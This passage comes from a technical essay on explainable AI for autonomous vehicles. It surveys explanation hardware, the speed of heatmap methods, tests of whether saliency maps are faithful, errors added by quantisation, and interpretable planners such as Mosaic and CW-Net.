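Only the rough sizes of these timings matter here, because small differences probably reflect the software. In the same benchmark, SmoothGrad took 20.9 milliseconds, less than a single saliency map, even though it averages saliency maps over several noisy copies of the image. Even with tuning, occlusion is unlikely to meet a 100-millisecond deadline.

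Outside driving, the same times can be good enough. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate cancer images, reports 0.04 seconds per image tile for a class activation map, a relative of Grad-CAM, and about a minute for a whole slide, a delay a pathologist can accept. For very small devices, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) reports 43 to 45 milliseconds for similar maps, but those times do not come from the Cortex-M7, the low-power chip the method is intended for.

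### The first explanation hardware

Hardware designs for feature attribution began to appear in 2022 and 2023. Bhat and colleagues observed that a backward pass needs almost the same arithmetic as a forward pass. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. The backward pass does the same with the kernels rotated by 180 degrees and the input and output channels swapped. A chip can therefore use the same multipliers for both passes by reading the weights from memory in a different order for the backward pass.

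The chip also needs less memory than standard software, which keeps all activations from the forward pass because training uses them to adjust the weights. Attribution doesn't change the weights, so for each ReLU the chip stores only one bit, which records whether its input was positive. The network's pooling layers keep the largest of every four values, and the chip stores two bits to record which one that was. The two pooling layers need 16,384 and 8,192 bits and the ReLU layer needs 128, a total of 24.7 kilobits. Storing the activations would have taken 3.4 megabits, 137 times as much.

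Bhat and colleagues designed versions for three FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. In simulation, the smallest took 43.5 milliseconds for the decision alone and 66.8 with a heatmap. The largest took 15.3 and 26.4 milliseconds. Generating the heatmap added roughly 50 to 72 percent to the running time. It needed hardly any extra memory or multipliers, but the control logic for the second pass raised logic-cell use on the smallest chip from 72 to 99 percent.

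The test network classified images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have about a two-thousandth as many pixels as an image from the shuttle's camera. Bhat and colleagues measured speed and hardware use, but not whether the heatmaps were faithful.

The explainable processing unit is a custom chip rather than a reconfigured one. CastLab at KAIST, a South Korean university, announced a conference paper on the design in *Junsoo Kim's paper on Explainable AI Processor is accepted* (2023). The conference paper's title gives the chip's efficiency as 26.55 TOPS/W, or 26.55 trillion operations per joule of energy. KAIST engineers made the chip in a 28-nanometre process. It produces 367 heatmaps a second for ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, or one every 2.7 milliseconds on average.

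The ReLU rules set many values in the backward pass to zero, and multiplying by zero wastes time and energy. Much of the chip's gain comes from a computing core that handles zeros efficiently, which raises the core's throughput by up to 9.48 times. Dividing work flexibly between decision and explanation cuts traffic to external memory by 63.7 percent. Compressing the heatmaps and pruning gradients together make the heatmaps about seven times smaller. But pruning also changes the explanation, and figures for speed, chip area and energy do not measure whether the pruned heatmap still describes the decision.

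Bhat and Raychowdhury sped up integrated gradients without adding circuits. In one example, they faded an image in from black. A quarter of the way along, the network already gave the correct class a probability of 0.83, against 0.89 for the full image. Most of the change in the output happened over a short stretch of the path, so most evenly spaced steps fell outside it. Their method divides the path into a few intervals, measures the change in probability across each, and allots steps in proportion to the square root of that change. With this method, a graphics processor computed explanations 2.6 to 3.6 times as fast at the same precision.

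They measured precision by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. A small gap means the steps approximate the integral well, but it does not show that the integral identifies what the network relied on. A 3.6-fold reduction would still leave about 56 of 200 steps. The number of steps needed varies from image to image, so a device with a fixed deadline would have to cap the number, and could report the remaining gap along with the heatmap.

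Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, computed explanations on Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), an accelerator that can perform 65,536 small multiplications in one clock cycle. They rewrote three methods as matrix operations: integrated gradients, Shapley values, and model distillation, which fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour and explains that model instead. Their headline speedup of 39 times is for model distillation compared with an ordinary processor. Compared with a graphics processor, the average speedup was about 4 times for distillation, 2.9 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for Shapley values.

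Pan and Mishra's fastest result was ten explanations in 0.8 seconds, or 80 milliseconds each, using integrated gradients. Their slowest on the TPU was ten in 36.8 seconds, using distillation. The TPU had 128 cores and ran in Google's cloud, so these times are weak evidence of what a vehicle could do. Pan and Mishra measured time and energy in detail but illustrated the quality of the explanations only with examples, such as a heatmap that highlights a cat's face and ear.

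### Since 2025

Newer work aims to compute explanations with less energy and while a system is running. XAIedge, a 2025 framework for TPU-based edge devices (computers inside or close to the product), allows small arithmetic errors to reduce energy use. It is twice as energy-efficient as exact explanation hardware, with comparable accuracy. But scores that closely match the exact ones can still misrepresent how the model reached its decision if the exact scores do.

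*XAI-on-RAN* is unusual because it measured both speed and a form of fidelity. Its network predicts the data rate of a mobile connection from a few signal measurements. In each cycle, the prediction takes 5.2 milliseconds, and explaining it using integrated gradients with only five steps adds 2.8. Including communication, the cycle takes 8.1 milliseconds with an explanation and 5.3 without. The explanation also raises graphics processor use from about 63 to 73 percent. Shapley values with 16 samples would add about 15 milliseconds, according to a separate timing outside the live system.

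To test fidelity, the study measured how well a simple linear formula based on the scores reproduced the network's output for similar inputs, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Integrated gradients reached about 0.7 to 0.9 and Shapley values 0.4 to 0.7. Attention weights, which the network produces anyway, were the fastest to process, at 0.6 milliseconds, but the least faithful by this measure, staying below 0.4. Five steps may be too few for a camera image because it has millions of inputs and passes through a much deeper network.

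Transformers have made explanation hardware harder to design. Bhat and colleagues, the KAIST engineers, and Pan and Mishra all tested convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from them using a calculation called attention. Saliency maps and integrated gradients still work in principle, but methods tailored to a network's structure need new rules.

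One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes shares of the output score, called relevance, back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total the same. A version called AttnLRP has rules for attention. For example, when attention multiplies two quantities, each receives half of the relevance. Nishankar and colleagues timed AttnLRP at 57.4 milliseconds on the original type of vision transformer, but could not apply it to the other six transformers in their benchmark because nobody had published rules for those models' forms of attention. A chip with AttnLRP's rules built into its circuits could therefore become obsolete when the manufacturer changes the network. *HiLRP* (2026) proposes avoiding this by building explanations from basic attention operations that different transformers share.

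Another approach is to train a network to produce the scores directly. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) uses 500 altered copies of each image to approximate Shapley values as reference scores, but its trained model outputs scores in a single forward pass. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer that scores individual pixels, not just patches. Such explainers would suit existing accelerators, which already run forward passes quickly. However, the scores are themselves predictions and could be wrong for a scene unlike the training images, such as the shuttle's asphalt patch.

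Transformers don't seem to have an equivalent of the KAIST chip yet. Even chips that run transformers without explaining them are at an early stage. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) found few accelerators designed for vision transformers and almost no tests of them on edge devices, although one small transformer runs in only about 1.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 12.

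### Every frame or only the hard stops

A designer also has to decide how often the chip should compute an explanation. Suppose the shuttle's perception network takes 40 milliseconds per frame and all other driving tasks take 30, which leaves 30 of the 100 milliseconds between frames. If a backward pass adds 50 to 72 percent to the network's time, as on the FPGAs, a saliency map takes 20 to 29 milliseconds, which just fits in the remaining time. Integrated gradients with 200 steps take 12 to 14 seconds if the chip runs the steps one after another.

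The expensive method becomes practical if the shuttle explains only selected events. Suppose a trigger fires five times a day and the unit explains two seconds of driving each time:

| | Saliency map for every frame | Integrated gradients for triggered events |
|---|---|---|
| Frames explained in a ten-hour day | 360,000 | 100 |
| Time per explanation | 20 to 29 ms | 12 to 14 s |
| Total computing time | 2 to 2.9 hours | 20 to 23 minutes |
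| When it must finish | Before the next frame | Any time before the stored images are deleted |

If the processor draws the same power in both cases, the triggered explanations use about a seventh of the energy, even though each takes hundreds of times as long. The unit can compute them while the shuttle is parked, when a delay cannot affect the brakes.

While the shuttle is moving, computing an explanation may sometimes delay the planner even if the average computation time is short enough. According to *GCAPS* (2024), the standard scheduling on commercial graphics processors gives designers little control over which task runs first, so urgent tasks can take an unpredictable time. *GCAPS* changes the driver software to protect them from less urgent work. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses delays within a single task by controlling which of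 its parts run at the same time, which cuts the worst-case time by up to 32.8 percent compared with earlier methods. A designer who wants to explain every frame needs timing guarantees of this kind, and a rule that abandons a late heatmap rather than delaying the next decision.

The trigger can depend on what people need to know. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a ship navigation system that generates an explanation when its planner first departs from the set course. The system simulates the voyage ahead in five-second steps, so the human supervisor can receive the explanation before the ship turns. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simulated car gives an explanation when safety forces it to depart from a passenger's request, for example by slowing for a red light after a request to drive fast. Explanations of minor speed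 changes added little. Neither system uses heatmaps, but both suggest that people seldom need explanations as often as ten times a second.

Explaining every frame does not depend on a trigger, but it is of limited help with missed objects because a backward pass has to start from an output. If the shuttle overlooks a cyclist, its object list has no cyclist to explain. The unit could start from the low "cyclist" score at the cyclist's position in the image, but it would first have to know that position. An engineer with the stored image can supply it later.

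A device can also avoid computing some explanations. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (Singh and Roy, 2026) describes a system that stores explanations on nearby servers and reuses them for similar inputs. In tests that included a fleet of 80 vehicles, the system had a stored explanation for 72 percent of requests. The average wait was 42 milliseconds, compared with 127 when the device computed its own explanations, and fidelity fell slightly, from 0.941 to 0.923. Singh and Roy assume that users can wait between milliseconds and seconds, and think such delays would probably be unacceptable in real-time control.

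Reusing stored explanations is particularly risky for rare errors. The system looks for an earlier input that resembles the new one and led to the same prediction, and it rechecks the stored explanation only if the model has changed since. Suppose a van had stopped on the repaired stretch of road the week before. The two images might look alike, and the network would output "stopped vehicle" for both. The engineer investigating the passenger's broken wrist could then receive the stored heatmap of the van.

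## Do computed heatmaps show what the model relied on?

Even a heatmap of the shuttle's own image, rather than the van's, may highlight pixels that had little to do with the braking. The engineer has no correct heatmap to check it against, because making one would require already knowing what the network relied on. Judging by eye doesn't help much, because a heatmap that highlights the objects a person would look at is plausible whether or not it is faithful. Researchers therefore change the image, the network or the training task, and check whether the heatmap fits the result.

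### Deleting and inserting pixels

In a deletion test, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap scores highest, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should collapse early. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so confidence should rise early. The score for each test is usually the area under the confidence curve, which is the average confidence over the whole process. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

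Suppose the shuttle's network gives "stopped vehicle" a probability of 0.90, and a program deletes the image a quarter at a time, following two different heatmaps:

| Share of image deleted | Asphalt and tree shadow ranked first | Sky ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deletion score | 0.23 | 0.65 |

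The low score shows that the output depends on the pixels the program removed early, but not why. The network might respond to the asphalt's dark colour, its straight edges or its position in the lane, and the heatmap could look the same in all three cases.

A common objection is that deletion creates unnatural images. The network probably never saw a street with black squares in it during training, so its confidence may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Deletion could also fail to remove the evidence. On the shuttle, a black square pasted over dark asphalt is still a dark rectangle in the lane, and the network might go on detecting a vehicle.

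Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reduce the problem by filling each deleted region from a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the colours and removes the texture. They acknowledge that the filled image is still partly implausible and that different fillings give different measurements. A developer can repeat the test with several fillings, including ordinary road surface, and can also delete regions in random order. If random deletion lowers confidence as fast as deletion in the heatmap's order, the heatmap's ranking carries no useful information.

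### Randomising the weights

A more basic check is whether the heatmap depends on the trained network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmap should differ from the original. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation, the method that discards negative values on the way back, stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights.

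Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. They compare such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in an image without any trained network.

After randomisation, the integrated gradients heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. The engineer would not see that difference on a screen that shows only the size of each score, without its sign.

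Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation behaves this way. They began with a small convolutional network with random weights. Each filter responds to a patch of the image only if the patch somewhat resembles the filter. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that responded and multiplies them by positive numbers. When many of them are added together, their random differences cancel out, leaving the part they share, which is the patch itself. The heatmap is therefore approximately the original image, whichever output it is meant to explain. A saliency map uses both positive and negative multipliers, so the shared part cancels too, leaving noise.

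The argument is less exact for trained networks. Trained filters discard some patches, such as those without edges, and guided backpropagation recovers the rest. Nie and colleagues tested this by altering a picture of a panda very slightly, so that a trained network labelled it "busby", a military fur hat. The saliency map changed significantly, but the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet hardly changed, even though the network's decision was different.

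This matters for hardware because the FPGA design by Bhat and colleagues has three built-in methods, including guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. Nie and colleagues found that DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation in networks with max-pooling layers, such as the FPGA test network. Of the three methods, guided backpropagation produces the most zeros in the backward pass, and chips such as KAIST's save energy by handling zeros efficiently. Some of those zeros come from discarding negative values, the step that Nie and colleagues say makes the heatmaps insensitive to the decision. A designer who chose guided backpropagation to save energy could get a shuttle whose heatmaps for "stopped vehicle" and "cyclist" both show the outlines of the asphalt, the bin and the kerb.

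### Planting a known cause

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have decided the outcome of the randomisation test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network's heatmap may highlight it. A correct heatmap for a trained network would highlight the digit too.

They built tasks in which they knew what determined the correct label. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label, so a network that learned the task had to use the espresso and ignore the baboon. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso, as plain gradients did. A random network's heatmap covered both photographs.

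The two findings are compatible if the early layers learned to filter out baboons during training. Guided backpropagation would then show which objects the early layers let through, but not which of those objects led to a particular output. The shuttle's network has to detect vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the same image, so its early layers can't discard any of them. The engineer needs to know which pixels led to "stopped vehicle".

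Binder and colleagues defend guided backpropagation on other grounds. On 1,000 photographs, its scores predicted the effect of covering parts of the image substantially better than plain or integrated gradients did, although it did worse in the randomisation test. They conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that do, for two reasons. First, a heatmap of pure noise gets an excellent score, because the noise before randomisation doesn't match the noise afterwards. Second, randomising the weights leaves some of the network's behaviour intact, because many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same.

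Testing a heatmap method on a planted cause gives better evidence of faithfulness because the right answer is known. But success shows only that the method finds similar causes in a network trained on an artificial task. The shuttle's network may combine dozens of weak cues, which a method that finds a single planted cause may miss.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

Some limits are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties, which is why many people prefer them.

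Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether such scores reveal how the output would respond if one feature changed somewhat, for example whether it would rise or fall. They prove that, in the worst case, any test based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the test is positive when the model has the behaviour, and specificity is the probability that the test is negative when the model doesn't have it. A coin toss would score 0.5 on both, so these scores are no better than guessing.

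Two detectors, A and B, whose only input is the brightness of the asphalt patch, show why. The baseline brightness is 0 and the actual brightness is 0.4. Both detectors output 0.10 at the baseline and 0.90 at the actual brightness, so completeness gives the patch a score of 0.80 in both. But at 0.4, A's output is still rising, while B's peaked at 0.3 and is falling. Making the patch slightly brighter would therefore strengthen the false detection in A and weaken it in B, even though the patch has the same score in both.

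The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour farther away, as neural networks of moderate size can. The theorem doesn't apply to a model known to be linear, and for small enough changes the plain gradient gives a reliable answer.

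A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On the three image datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, while an engineer usually asks about a region such as the asphalt patch. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments are weaker evidence for regions.

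Their alternative is to query the model directly. In their example, finding out whether any of ten pixels matters takes about 20,000 forward passes, given an assumption about how abruptly the output can change. At 40 milliseconds per pass, the shuttle's chip would need about 13 minutes. A specific question takes far fewer passes. For example, replacing the asphalt patch with plain road and rerunning the network takes only one.

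Different methods also contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed had encountered this in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the same research found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. A conflict between two methods is informative only if both measure the same thing against the same baseline. In the small network worked by hand earlier, saliency and Shapley values gave different scores, though each was correct by its own definition.

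*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, points out that changing the settings within one method can also change the heatmap. Agreement between methods doesn't prove much either, since several can be wrong together. An explainability unit that computes two heatmaps and reports only their overlap would therefore be more cautious, but it wouldn't necessarily show more accurately what the model relied on.

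### Errors that the device adds

Researchers usually test heatmaps on networks with 32-bit weights. Many devices quantise the network, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and energy. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, rounded the weights of five image classifiers to 8 and 4 bits and compared the heatmaps with those of the 32-bit versions. In the table, 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no linear relationship:

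| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The effect on the heatmaps ranged from negligible to almost total, while accuracy fell only marginally. The heatmaps changed most for MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, which are compact networks suited to small devices. LIME relies on random samples, which might account for part of the change, although the same procedure gave nearly identical heatmaps for DenseNet161.

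Deletion and insertion scores changed much less. For EfficientNet-B0 with LIME, the insertion score exceeded the deletion score by 0.16 at full precision and 0.18 at 8 bits, even though the two sets of heatmaps had little in common. Either several different sets of pixels support the same output, or the test is too coarse to distinguish the heatmaps. Either way, a stable deletion score does not show that quantisation left the explanation unchanged.

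The heatmaps differed most when quantisation changed the decision. On images that the full-precision network classified correctly and the 8-bit version got wrong, the average correlation between their Grad-CAM heatmaps was negative for every network, from −0.05 to −0.63, meaning the two heatmaps mostly highlighted different parts of the image.

An engineer who analyses the shuttle's braking with a full-precision copy on a workstation could therefore explain a decision the shuttle never made. If rounding caused the false detection, the copy might not detect a vehicle. Rabbi and colleagues leave open whether an explanation should describe the original network or the compressed one. After an accident it has to describe the compressed one, because that is the network that braked. Even if a copy's outputs match the shuttle's, its attributions may still differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*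 (2026) examines models that agree in their predictions but differ in their attributions. Model distillation has the same problem, because it explains a simpler model in place of the original.

These measurements cover only two small tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, and no transformers. Rabbi and colleagues also rounded only the weights, whereas many accelerators round the activations too. Rounding turns a smooth curve into a staircase with zero gradient on every step. To get a usable heatmap, the chip has to compute the backward pass as if it had not rounded the activations, so the gradients describe a smoothed version of the network.

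The arithmetic used to compute a heatmap can add further errors. *ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) describes XAIedge, a framework that saves energy by replacing exact multiplication with an approximate version that has 11 levels of accuracy. In one image example, level 1 captured the critical features, level 2 suppressed them, level 4 highlighted unwanted ones and level 6 worked well again, so more accurate arithmetic did not always give a better heatmap. A standard measure of signal quality hardly changed between levels and would not have revealed the problem. The reported correlations were close to zero throughout, at 0.02 even for level 11, which is as accurate as ordinary 32-bit multiplication. This makes it hard to judge from this example how much the approximation degraded the heatmaps. The framework's published accuracy table covers only the classifiers' predictions, not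 the heatmaps.

Pruning gradients, as the KAIST chip does, can remove evidence spread across many small values. Suppose 100 connections each pass a value of 0.01 back to one pixel, and a single connection passes 0.5 to another. The first pixel should score 1 and the second 0.5. If the chip discards every value below 0.05, the first pixel scores 0 and the second appears brighter.

### What a developer could test before release

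The tests need to run on the chip that goes into the product, with its final weights and settings. The developer can find errors in computing the explanation by comparing the chip's heatmap with an exact calculation for the same quantised network. Comparing that network with the full-precision one shows whether compression changed what the network relies on. For integrated gradients, the chip can also check its arithmetic by adding up the scores, with a tolerance such as the 0.005 to 0.02 that Bhat and Raychowdhury used.

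Weight randomisation is useful as a pass-or-fail test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that locate objects, like the shuttle's. As another check, based on the panda example, a developer can request heatmaps for "stopped vehicle" and "cyclist" from the same image. If the heatmaps are nearly identical even though the evidence for the two lies in different places, the method is unsuitable for explaining individual detections.

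Replay is a more realistic version of the planted-cause test. The developer collects, say, 200 recorded false detections and edits one region at a time until the detection disappears. This counterfactual test establishes a cause for each case in the deployed network itself, and the developer can then count how often the heatmap's brightest area falls on that cause. The set should also include cases with two sufficient causes, such as the asphalt and the shadow. *XAI-Units* (2025) turns tests of explanation methods into unit tests, the short automatic checks that programmers run whenever software changes.

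The developer should report the worst results as well as the average. For EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits, the Grad-CAM correlation averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so on some images the heatmaps had little in common. The developer should also repeat the tests after every software update, since new weights can change what the network relies on and how well the heatmap shows it.

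## What changes when the explanation is part of the decision path?

A developer has to run all these tests because a heatmap comes from a separate procedure, which can be wrong about the network. The developer could instead build the device to decide from quantities a person can understand. The engineer investigating the shuttle's braking could then look up those quantities instead of estimating what mattered. But the developer first has to find understandable quantities that are good enough to drive with, and a quantity may not mean what its name suggests.

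### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for this approach in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If a simple explanatory model agrees with the black box in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. The user also has to check both the model and its explanation. A lecture in the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that post hoc methods can double the sources of error.

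Rudin also disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and whose formula is secret. A model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She therefore proposes that nobody use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

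The usual reply is that this works for tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, but not for raw images. One image from the shuttle's 2-megapixel camera consists of about six million colour values, and no single value indicates a vehicle. The same vehicle produces different values when it moves slightly or a cloud passes. A rule to brake whenever a certain pixel is dark would be easy to read but useless. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and give explanations of the form "this looks like that". But a neural network still computes the resemblance, and a person may not see what the two parts have in common.

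The reply is weaker for planning, because a planner can work from a list of objects with positions and speeds, much like Rudin's tables. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark that scores driving from 0 to 100. PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, scored 92.12 in traffic that reacts to the car. FlowDrive, a network that learned from recorded drives, scored 85.37. PDM-Closed also did better on interPlan, a set of more unusual scenes, with 41.23 against 36.96. However, another learned planner, GIGAFLOW, beat PDM-Closed on nuPlan with 93.8, even though PDM-Closed was designed to do well on that benchmark. Still, the results give little support to the idea that readable planning must be much worse. They don't apply to perception, because these planners start from lists of objects.

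### Rules, trees and logic circuits

The simplest readable planner is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question or to an action. The questions in the shuttle's tree might be whether there is an object in the lane, whether it is closer than 15 metres, and whether the shuttle is moving faster than 5 metres per second. If all three answers are yes, the shuttle brakes. The path through the tree is the explanation, so producing it takes no extra computation. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endings, but each decision involves only ten questions, so an engineer can easily check a single decision even if the whole tree is too large to take in.

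At the asphalt patch, the tree would report an object in the lane 14 metres ahead. That explanation would be faithful, but the perception network would supply the answer to the first question, and the tree couldn't show why the network was wrong.

Tsetlin machines, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, learn their rules from examples. The inputs are true-or-false statements. Each rule, called a clause, joins some of them with "and", for example "object in lane and closer than 15 metres and not moving". Some clauses vote for an output and others vote against it. If five clauses for braking and two against it are true, braking wins by three votes, and the explanation is those seven clauses.

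Each clause has a small counter for every possible condition. During training, the counter moves up or down after each example, and its position determines whether the clause includes that condition. The trained machine uses mostly logic gates and counting, with few or none of the multiplications that take up most of a neural network's time. This suits low-power chips, and engineers have built research chips that classify small black-and-white images this way.

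However, the clauses are only as readable as their inputs. An engineer can make sense of "closer than 15 metres" but not of a clause about 40 separate pixels. For camera images, low energy use is a stronger argument for Tsetlin machines than explainability.

### Readable choices between unreadable proposals

Many designs leave the images to a network and make only the decisions after it readable. The nuclear-store rover that Luckcuck and colleagues describe works this way, with a program that reasons from explicit beliefs and plans. Besides explaining its decisions, such a program can be verified before deployment. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, can prove that the program's decisions always satisfy a given property. In Luckcuck and colleagues' example, the property is that the rover will eventually believe it has reached its goal. The proof covers only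 what the program does with its beliefs, which may be false. If the vision network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover will take an unnecessary detour, and the proof will still hold.

Le Large and colleagues apply the same idea to driving. Their system, Mosaic, runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive*, a version of FlowDrive with added rules. Each proposes a trajectory, and a shared safety check rejects any trajectory predicted to cause a collision within two seconds. Mosaic scores the remaining trajectories and picks the best. If both fail, it makes an emergency stop.

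The score is a short formula in which every quantity lies between 0 and 1:

score = safety × progress gate × (7 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 14

Safety falls to zero if, for example, the trajectory leaves the road entirely, and the progress gate penalises standing still. Suppose the shuttle used this formula to choose between slowing down and steering around an obstacle, with safety and the progress gate at 1 for both:

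| Trajectory | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Steer around | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The engineer can see that Mosaic chose to slow the shuttle because doing so kept it farther from a collision, even though it made less progress. Mosaic can also attribute each rejection to a particular planner and reason.

Across 1,118 simulated scenes, each of the two planners caused 25 collisions when run alone with its original safety check. Mosaic, which combines the planners under a stricter shared check, caused 16. The stricter check accounts for that improvement, since the planners caused only 17 and 15 collisions when each ran alone with it. Combining the planners instead improved the overall driving score, to 94.18 from their individual scores of 92.37 and 93.37.

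Mosaic can show why it preferred FlowDrive*'s trajectory to the alternative, but not why FlowDrive* proposed it. In 52.6 percent of time steps, the two trajectories had equal scores and Mosaic chose FlowDrive*'s by default, so the recorded reason for those choices would be a tie-break. The safety check also relies on the list of objects. If the list includes a vehicle that isn't there, the check could reject a safe trajectory and give a collision as the reason.

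A design can produce an explanation alongside each decision without using the explanation to make that decision. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) train a planner with penalties for breaking six rules, covering matters such as collisions, speed limits and comfort. While the car drives, a small extra network estimates how strongly each rule bears on the current trajectory, measured by how much the rule's penalty would change if the trajectory changed slightly. The rules shaped the planner during training, and the estimates appear together with the trajectory. But the extra network doesn't alter the trajectory, so its output is a post hoc explanation and needs the same tests as a heatmap.

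### Concept layers

A concept layer brings readable quantities into the network itself. The standard form, the concept bottleneck model, dates from 2020 and has two parts. As PyC Team's *Concept Bottleneck Models* sets out, an encoder g turns the input x into k numbers between 0 and 1, each an estimate of the probability that a named concept is present. A second part, f, then predicts the output y from those numbers:

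concepts = g(x)

y = f(concepts)

In a common test, the inputs are photographs of birds, the concepts are 112 features such as "has yellow belly", and the output is one of 200 species. Developers train g on images that people have labelled with the concepts, and f to predict the right output from the concepts.

Besides reading the concepts, a person can change one and rerun f. If the layer wrongly reports a yellow belly, an ornithologist can set that number to 0 and see whether the predicted species changes. An engineer could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to 0 and see whether the shuttle still brakes. This counterfactual test requires no image editing and takes little time because f is usually much smaller than g.

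The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance which concepts matter and then label many examples. If the list has no concept for road repairs, the layer can't output one.

### How CW-Net changes a planner

CW-Net adds a concept layer to a planner that already works. Kenny and colleagues, a team from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, started with their experimental planner, which picks the highest-scoring of 143 candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τ₁₄₃. One network summarises the scene as a list of numbers, h. Another, E, combines h with each candidate, and a final part, R, turns the result into a score:

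original choice = argmaxᵢ R(E(h, τᵢ))

Here "argmaxᵢ" means "the candidate i for which the following score is highest". The output of E is another unlabelled list of numbers, so an engineer can see that braking won but not why. CW-Net inserts a concept classifier, C, after E, and replaces R with a new scoring part, R′:

CW-Net's choice = argmaxᵢ R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The choice has to pass through the concepts because R′ receives only those, not h, the trajectory or the output of E. If two scenes produced the same concept values for every candidate, the scores would be the same too.

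Kenny and colleagues left the earlier networks unchanged, trained C with labelled driving scenes, and trained R′ to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. In simulation, the two versions differed by less than 1 percent on every measure of driving. CW-Net is still a new planner that imitates the old one, and the two may choose differently in some frames even if their average results are close. Its concepts can explain the car's decisions when CW-Net is driving. If the original planner drove and CW-Net only ran beside it, the concepts would be a post hoc explanation of the original planner's decisions, taken from an imitation of it.

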